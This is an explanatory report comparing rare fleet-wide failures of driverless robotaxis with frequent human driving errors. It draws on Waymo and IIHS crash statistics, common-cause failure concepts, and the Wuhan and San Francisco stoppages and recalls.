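# Comparing rare failures of automated fleets with frequent human error

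## What is being compared when automation is set against human operators?

Before regulators let a machine take over a dangerous task, they usually compare its safety with that of the people now doing it. Engineers have made such comparisons for aircraft, nuclear plants and computer networks, and cities now make them for driverless taxis (robotaxis). The usual method is to count accidents. In early counts on the road, the machines have done better. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

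Human drivers mostly fail one at a time, each for their own reasons, but thousands of robotaxis run the same program and share any mistake in it. Such a mistake may never matter, or it may cause occasional crashes for months. In the worst case, it could make a large part of the fleet fail on the same day. Accident counts can miss this difference, which raises the question of when a lower accident rate justifies accepting a small chance of a very large loss.

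### Accident rates, exposure and expected loss

The per-event accident rate, or accident rate, is the number of accidents divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened, such as miles for cars, flights for aircraft, or the number of times a plant calls on an emergency generator to start (called "demands"). *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives figures of about 6.7 million police-reported crashes and about 3.2 trillion miles driven each year on American roads, which is a rate of about 2.1 crashes per million miles.

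Crash counts can mislead because they don't account for miles driven. Between July 2021 and November 2023, companies reported more than 2,400 US crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems and nearly 340 of cars with full automation. Teslas accounted for most of the first group, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes more to the number of Teslas on the road than to any greater danger per mile. Mileage figures are hard to get because companies must report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for companies that don't.

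Expected loss is a broader measure: the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Take an invented case, the worked example. Human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year. The fleet that replaces them causes 200 ordinary deaths a year and has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that kills 20,000 people. The fleet's expected loss is

200 + (0.01 × 20,000) = 400 deaths a year,

which is 600 fewer than the human drivers cause. On this measure the fleet wins comfortably, but the two halves of the 400 rest on very different knowledge. Anyone can count the 200 ordinary deaths at the end of a year. The other 200 come from a probability that somebody had to estimate, and in most decades nothing would happen to confirm or refute the estimate.

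The figure of 20,000 deaths is deliberately extreme. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,488 vehicles when it recalled its whole fleet in November 2026. Reaching 20,000 deaths with that fleet would take four or five per vehicle. The example describes a future in which automated cars have replaced human drivers on a large scale.

### What the units of a fleet share

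A fleet here means all the units in service that share software, hardware, maps, remote services or an operator. A fleet-wide fault is a single fault or trigger that can make many of those units fail, at once or one after another.

The most obvious thing the vehicles in an automated fleet share is their code. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because, according to the American vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the software "may allow the vehicle to enter a closed freeway construction zone" and keep driving. NHTSA stated that all of the recalled vehicles had the defect, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). One robotaxi that misreads a row of traffic cones is therefore evidence about all the others, whereas a human driver who makes the same mistake tells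 us almost nothing about the driver in the next car. The defect does no harm, though, until a car meets the situation that exposes it, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-freeway events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

The software is trained on a database of labelled images to tell a pedestrian from a tree, so a gap in that database similarly affects every car that runs the resulting model. Maps and updates also reach the whole fleet. As a stopgap in another recall in 2026, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed the maps in its cars, and every affected vehicle had the changes by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). No authority could retrain several thousand human drivers that thoroughly, but a bad update could reach the whole fleet in the same way.

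Cars in an automated fleet can also fail together because they rely on the same outside services. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes how 20 Cruise robotaxis lost their connection to the remote-operations centre and caused a massive traffic jam that trapped another driver. A bad batch of parts from one supplier can likewise end up in many vehicles. An attacker who finds a way into one car's software has probably found a way into every car that runs it, whereas misleading a thousand human drivers would require something that fooled each of them.

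Nuclear engineers call the failure of two or more units from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) says that such a failure requires both a cause, such as a design error, and a "coupling factor", the condition through which that cause reaches several components. Coupling factors include common hardware, design, maintenance, operating staff, procedures and environment. Robotaxis that one company builds, updates and supervises share most of these.

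The analogy with reactors is limited because robotaxis do not back each other up. A reactor has several pumps or generators so that one can stand in for another, and a common-cause failure is dangerous because it removes that backup. Robotaxi accidents add together, so the important quantity is how many of the thousands of cars on the road fail.

A shared cause of failure does not always disable every component exposed to it. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a database to which nine countries contribute records from their nuclear plants. It holds 2,197 events, and in 173 of them, about 8%, every redundant component in the group failed. For digital control equipment, this happened in 5 of 10 events. Ten events are far too few to establish a rate, but they are enough to justify asking whether software behaves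 differently from pumps and valves.

### Simultaneous faults, repeating faults and cascades

Fleet-wide faults can be simultaneous or repeating. A simultaneous fault affects many units within minutes or hours, before anyone can intervene. The stranded Cruise cars are a mild example, since the main loss was time. A repeating fault causes separate accidents over weeks or years until someone finds and fixes it. Both count as common-cause failures. The NRC notes that dependent failures "do not have to be simultaneous in a literal sense", and that poor maintenance, for instance, may make the failure times of several components cluster.

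Waymo's trouble with school buses is a repeating fault. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars in some circumstances stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights went out. The Austin, Texas, school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo updated every affected car by November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after that date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

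The total harm from a repeating fault therefore depends on how quickly people notice the pattern and whether their first repair works. With a simultaneous fault, people may have no chance to learn from the first accident before the rest occur. The fault that kills 20,000 in the worked example is simultaneous.

In a cascade, one unit's failure causes the next. Cummings describes "phantom braking", in which a self-driving car brakes hard for no obvious reason, and the car behind may run into it, followed by others further back. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the car industry's vocabulary for functional safety, classes cascading failures separately from common-cause failures, though it allows that a cascading failure can be the root cause of a common-cause one. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Longer gaps between cars will interrupt a pile-up but won't fix a shared software defect,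 which can cause the same crash in Phoenix and in Atlanta.

ISO also has a narrower term, common-mode failure, for units that fail from one cause and in the same manner. Its example is a system that compares the readings of two identical temperature sensors. If the readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. If both sensors drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system misses the error.

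A common-cause failure can start inside the units, as with a software defect, or outside them, as with a blackout that darkens traffic lights and cuts mobile networks across a city. A blackout can strand cars that have nothing wrong with them by ordinary standards. The two causes often combine, when a defect present in every car goes unnoticed until an outside event exposes it. Cars come across closed freeway lanes at different times and places, so a weakness in handling closures tends to appear as a repeating fault. A blackout affects every car in the city within seconds, so a weakness in handling dark junctions would appear across the fleet at once. Human drivers face the same blackout, but some will slow down, some will stop and some will push through, while cars running the same program are likely to respond in the same way, whether well or badly.

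### Human errors are correlated too

Correlation here means how much one unit's failure raises the chance of another's in the same period. Failures with zero correlation are independent. Failures are correlated among human drivers as well as among machines. Fog and ice cause many drivers to make errors on the same morning, and drivers who had the same poor instruction may share a bad habit.

Holiday drinking is a well-documented case. From 2001 to 2005, crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver accounted for about 40% of American road deaths in the Christmas and New Year holiday periods, compared with about 28% in the rest of December, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts* (2007). The gap varies from year to year. For New Year 2021, the share was 40%, against 31% for the year as a whole, according to Carrier Management (2023). For New Year 2023, it was 34% against 30%, according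 to the National Safety Council's *New Year's Day*.

The share of deaths that involve alcohol can rise partly because fewer sober commuters are on the road, so total deaths matter too, and they rise much less. In the National Safety Council's *New Year's Day Holiday Period Estimate for 2026*, the average toll over six New Year holiday periods was 423 deaths, 12% more than the 379 in periods of similar length just afterwards. The difference is not statistically significant. A cause that impairs many drivers on the same nights thus adds perhaps 44 deaths across a country of more than 300 million people. Drink-driving kills far more people over a full year. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in alcohol-impaired-driving crashes in 2023, an average of one every 42 minutes. Each required a particular person to drink and then drive, so no single event could have caused them all in one afternoon.

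Human errors can cluster more tightly inside an organisation, where people work from the same instructions. The NRC's list of root causes for common-cause failures includes inadequate training of installation crews and faulty written procedures. The NRC gives the example of two motor-operated valves in a plant that controls its procedures badly. One valve fails because its limit switch is set wrongly, and the other might fail because its packing was badly installed. The two faults look unrelated, but both would come from the same weakness in management, and an inspector who checked only the limit switches would miss the connection.

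### Where human error goes

Supporters of driverless cars often cite an NHTSA statistic that human drivers cause 94% of accidents, which suggests that removing the driver would prevent nearly all accidents. Cummings objects that NHTSA described the driver's error as the last event in a causal chain and warned against reading it as the cause of the crash. Bad lighting or road design may have come earlier in the chain. She argues more broadly that automation moves human error from the end of that chain to the beginning, where programmers write the code.

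One of her cases is a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise traced the crash to a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct readings from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. People had built that model and judged it good enough for the road. Engineers can also make mistakes in maintenance, because streets change and a model that they leave alone becomes outdated. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses may recognise them less well. Remote supervision adds staff who must notice that a car has stopped and get it moving, and officials in San Francisco have questioned how well the companies do this.

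These cases establish that human error persists under automation, but not that there is as much of it, and the IIHS result suggests that there is a good deal less harm on the roads where Waymo operates. A design error can endanger people around every vehicle that shares the design, while a driver's lapse endangers only those around one car. Similarly, Chatri and colleagues report that the dominant causes of complete common-cause failures in the nuclear record are human actions in the design or operation of components, ahead of manufacturing defects.

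Experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have repeatedly found that versions of software developed by separate teams do not fail independently, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020). Two versions can still be more reliable than one, but an engineer who multiplies their failure probabilities together will usually overestimate their combined reliability.

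## How do driverless cars compare with human drivers in everyday crashes?

Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven. NHTSA estimates that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. For all of 2025, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths and a rate of 1.10. The rate was 1.38 in 2021, so a driverless car that only matched that year's drivers would now be worse than average.

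At the 2025 rate, one death occurs about every 91 million miles. Robotaxi companies have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths, so researchers mostly compare injury crashes, which are far more common.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to the company's published safety data. Their rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 0.01 per million miles, 95% lower than the benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The rates of crashes with any reported injury and of crashes in which an airbag went off were each 82% lower. The counts include every such crash, regardless of who caused it.

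The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.82%. This implies about 58 crashes for human drivers (55 / 0.9482) and about 3 for Waymo. The city figures imply that two of Waymo's crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. A 95% Poisson interval around a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% fewer than 58. The reduction is therefore large, but its exact size is uncertain. Three more serious crashes would double Waymo's rate and lower the reduction to about 90%.

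In its previous update, which covered 220 million miles to the end of March, Waymo (2026) had reported 47 fewer serious crashes, a 94% reduction. Those figures also imply about three serious crashes, so the next 50 million miles apparently added none. The injury figures are more reliable because they are based on more crashes, about 183 for Waymo and about 1,024 for the benchmark.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

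Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers, not the rate of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, the same rate as a robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its cars look about 75% more dangerous, relative to human drivers, than they are.

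For the counties where it operates, Waymo takes human crashes from police records and human mileage from state traffic estimates. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive, because people crash more often in dense districts than in quiet ones. If a robotaxi fleet did 80% of its driving downtown, the human crash rate downtown would get 80% of the weight in its benchmark.

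NHTSA researchers estimate that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This correction favors Waymo, but without it the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

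Waymo calculates its margin of error by assuming that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. Under this model, one crash does not make another more likely. That assumption is reasonable for everyday collisions, but it would not hold if a fault affected the whole fleet.

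### Outside checks

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies it helped with, and critics have asked for more independent evaluation, according to Quartz. The method has passed peer review. Reviewers can check a method and its arithmetic, but they do not usually audit a company's mileage. In Waymo's own research, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for "automated driving systems"). Waymo's later data have the same pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with a predicted 169.

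Insurance claims allow a comparison that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare third-party claims against Waymo's cars with those against human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims for Waymo. A second study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in that study, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 25 bodily-injury claims over the same distance.

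Waymo's cars are newer than most, which might explain some of the gap. Swiss Re therefore also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%. Waymo lists the first study as peer-reviewed and the second as still under review.

The IIHS figure of 81% fewer injury crashes comes from a more independent study that IIHS funded. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report a dented door, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 crashes, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

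Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so the driverless rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The sorting was subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a reportable crash, which raises Waymo's rate. They had to rely on Waymo for the driverless mileage. Their paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

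The two sources agree closely on the overall reduction in injury crashes, but much less on individual cities:

| Area | Waymo's data: Waymo | Waymo's data: human benchmark | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo | Teoh and colleagues: human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
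| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | not covered | not covered |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

*Injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's data run through June 2026 and those of Teoh and colleagues through December 2024.*

The San Francisco benchmarks differ by a factor of five. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive and added an allowance for unreported crashes. Adding the same allowance to the lower benchmark raises it from 1.27 to about 1.9. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still about 64% lower than that, compared with 90% lower than Waymo's own benchmark. The 64% figure comes from a comparison that is unfavourable to Waymo, because it sets driving in the city centre against human driving that includes the suburbs. The size of the difference in a city therefore depends heavily on which human drivers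 the analyst chooses.

The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is too small to confirm all of Waymo's detailed claims. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers have, but the study included only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, and its estimate ranges from 62% fewer than human drivers to more than three times as many. In Austin, where the cars had driven barely half a million miles, two crashes put Waymo's overall crash rate slightly above the human rate.

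In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their rate. This doesn't require mileage data, so the comparison can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' descriptions by crash type and compared the results with NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless cars was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

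A smaller share of single-vehicle crashes does not prove a lower rate, since a fleet could have too many crashes of every kind. The crash descriptions also come from the companies. NHTSA's coded data on where the vehicles touched indicate that the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 of the crashes, but the language model identified only 7 of these from the companies' text. Jang therefore used the coded data for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues used the same kind of text to decide which crashes were reportable, so they may have missed some, although they counted every crash with a recorded airbag deployment.

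### Where the comparison could mislead

Waymo and IIHS both compare driving on surface streets only. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Waymo has driven some freeway miles, but too few for a comparison. These crash rates therefore do not cover the type of road involved in the closed-freeway defect that led to Waymo's June 2026 recall. The cities in the data also get almost no snow, so the results are little evidence of how the cars would perform in a Boston or Chicago winter.

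The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that it therefore reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a sober, attentive passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi might want a stricter one. A rough calculation suggests that alcohol alone cannot explain the gap. Alcohol accounts for 30% of American road deaths. Removing that share of the 58 expected serious crashes leaves about 41, and Waymo's three crashes are still about 93% fewer.

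Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. They cannot explain the whole drop in injury crashes, because airbags go off in a Waymo whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cancel it.

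All of these rates describe Waymo. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 police-reportable crashes in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, but only Waymo's mileage was available. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so Waymo's record may well be better than the industry's.

Even Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. In the insurance-pricing paper, Jang treats each release as an abrupt change in risk, whereas a population of human drivers changes gradually. Waymo argues that pooling the versions is normal in safety research and that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, and together they imply that the version now on the road has a much shorter record than the total suggests, and that a new release could introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed.

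### Fatal crashes

According to Teoh and colleagues, companies reported to NHTSA no fatal crashes involving fully automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024. That period excludes the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Human drivers in the study had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of recording no fatal crashes over that distance.

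Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes for the longer period to June 2026, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most about three of the crashes in that category were fatal. This limit is approximate because Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at that same rate, they would have three or fewer by chance about 15% of the time, and none only about 0.25% of the time. The evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers, and not only less likely to injure, therefore depends on how many of those crashes were fatal.

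Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test the software against mistakes that people made, so they cannot reveal a mistake that only the software would make.

### What a crash rate leaves out

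In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh said that crash rates are an important measure of safety but one of many. A robotaxi that stops in a junction and blocks an ambulance, or drives past a stopped school bus, affects its company's crash rate only if there is a collision. Waymo also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not count untouched vehicles. The comparison would therefore miss a crash between two cars behind a robotaxi that braked for no reason.

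Crash rates also exclude events that have not happened. The fleet in the worked example causes 80% fewer ordinary deaths than human drivers, close to the 82% reduction that Waymo reports for injury crashes. In a year without the fleet-wide fault, the fleet's crash rate would be the same whether the chance of that fault was 1%, 10% or zero.

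## How have robotaxi fleets failed together?

Crash rates mostly describe cars that get into trouble one at a time, but many robotaxis can also fail at once. The two clearest examples so far occurred between December 2025 and March 2026. In each, robotaxis all over a city stopped in the road on the same day. In San Francisco, a blackout turned off the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars waited at junctions for human advice that came too slowly. In Wuhan, about 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic after what the police called a system failure. Neither event is known to have killed anyone.

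### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

*Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that calls to the Wuhan police hotline began at about 8:57 p.m. Videos showed Apollo Go cars stopped on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes one passenger's account to the Chinese outlet Red Star News. The car juddered as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. According to a message on the screen, the passenger should stay belted in and staff would arrive within about five minutes. Ten minutes later nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within twenty seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally, and the passenger left.

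Other cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and some passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Local media reported that some people spent nearly two hours inside.

Early the next morning, the police said their preliminary finding was a system failure and the exact cause was still under investigation. They said all the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video. Baidu ran hundreds of robotaxis in the city, so part of its fleet was either unaffected or off the road at that hour.

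Later press accounts give more detail than the police statement. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published on a Chinese news portal 100 days after the event, puts the number of cars at 80 to 100. According to the article, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" in their software that made each car stop where it was. Several drivers then ran into the back of stationary robotaxis. The police statement does not mention these collisions, but they are compatible with its report that nobody was hurt.

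The cloud explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It fits what the customer-service agent told the passenger that night, but an agent may know little about the cause, and 凤凰网 gives no source for its version. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. In early September, FintecDaily reported that promise but no findings, and noted that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs.

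If the explanation is right, the failure required both a cloud service that all the cars relied on and a shared rule for what to do without it. Losing the service would have mattered much less if the cars had been able to drive on to a safe place by themselves.

Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day. In April, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, called in officials from cities with robotaxis and asked local governments to review their operations. During the freeze, companies could not add robotaxis, start a test project or enter a new city. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running, but they could not expand either because of the fault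 in Baidu's system.

The freeze lasted about three months. Permits were in force again by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler traffic. That month it updated its user terms so that passengers who order a car accept network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks. Any of the four could stop many cars at once.

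### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The San Francisco stoppage is better documented because Waymo published an account of it and city officials later questioned the company in public. It began when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025).

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes also request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The person does not steer the car. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the person replies with advice about the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds.

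On that Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the blackout also produced what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" in requests from the cars. Replies were delayed, and cars stood still while they waited. Some stopped just before junctions and others in the middle of them, where drivers had to swerve around them. The company eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next day.

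Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Other accounts give this figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is probably a misreading, because one car can stop several times and Waymo had only about 2,500 cars across all five of its metropolitan areas.

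Most of the documented harm was to the emergency services. At least three robotaxis got in their way, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Staff, tow crews or first responders had to move more than 60 cars by hand.

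City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. One spent 53 minutes on hold on its hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises a Fast Company investigation of city records, which found that dispatchers called Waymo 31 times in all and spent nearly three hours on the line, on a day when emergency calls rose by 40%.

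### How the requests outran the staff

A remote support team that copes easily on a normal day can fall far behind in a blackout. Suppose a hypothetical city has 800 robotaxis and its remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, so the staff receive about 13 a minute (800 / 60), less than half of what they can handle. In a blackout, each car sends a request every five minutes, so the staff receive 160 a minute (800 / 5) and the backlog grows by 130 a minute.

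The backlog grows more slowly as more cars stop, because a waiting car sends no new requests. More than 400 cars would be waiting within the first five minutes. The backlog levels off once the cars still driving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. At 30 answers a minute, that leaves 150 cars driving (150 / 5 = 30) and 650 standing in the road, each waiting about 22 minutes for a reply (650 / 30). Doubling the staff would still leave 500 cars waiting.

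Chance alone would almost never overload this team. If the cars request help independently, the number of requests per minute follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 13. More than 30 would arrive in roughly one minute out of 40,000, or about once a month, and the staff would soon clear the excess. A company that planned its staffing from such records would think it had plenty of spare capacity. The blackout removes the independence because it gives every car the same reason to ask for help at the same time.

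Waymo's actual staffing is less clear. KQED reports that the company employed 70 remote operators in March 2026 for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. But according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives at the city's hearing that month declined to give the ratio of operators to cars or to say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic. Waymo's director of product management told the hearing that the company can add remote assistants as demand rises.

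Too few staff may not be the whole explanation. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested other explanations soon after the blackout. The power cut might have taken down wireless networks and kept advice from reaching the cars, or the cars' software might have rejected advice that did arrive. Poor management of the queue is the explanation closest to Waymo's own account, and Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes it as a wider problem in the industry. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff waste a reply if they answer the car at the back of such a line first, because it still cannot move.

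According to GSMinfo, six Waymos blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Smith argues that a system that treats each car as independent will have trouble clearing such jams, because someone has to decide which car should move first.

The confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early deployment. Waymo says the rule had worked in smaller outages and that the company was adapting it to the size of its fleet. Sending doubtful cases to a person is cautious when a fleet has 50 cars, but in a citywide emergency the number of doubtful cases grows with the fleet, so the staff must grow too. Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars data on regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with less delay. It also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave the supervisors no numbers. Since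 1 July 2026, California law has required operators of driverless cars to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds.

### Later stoppages

Two more stoppages followed in San Francisco in 2026. On 4 July, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The crowd also delayed human drivers, but robotaxis serving the same event and relying on the same depots can run low on charge together, and each one that runs out on the road lengthens the jam for the rest.

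On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and Waymos again blocked junctions, so the company paused its service. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company had the opposite problem in May, when one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software. Greater caution around water may have contributed to the November stoppage, though Waymo has not said so. Making every car stop more readily may remove a repeating fault but make a simultaneous one more likely, because a storm floods many streets at once.

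### Faults that repeat

Like the flooded-road recall, the June 2026 recall over closed freeway work zones concerned a repeating fault. It followed at least 13 incidents. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that six happened in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Some of the cars had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

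Waymo immediately restricted its freeway driving and resumed it in the summer. Its cars were then involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo took its cars off freeways in every city and filed a new recall.

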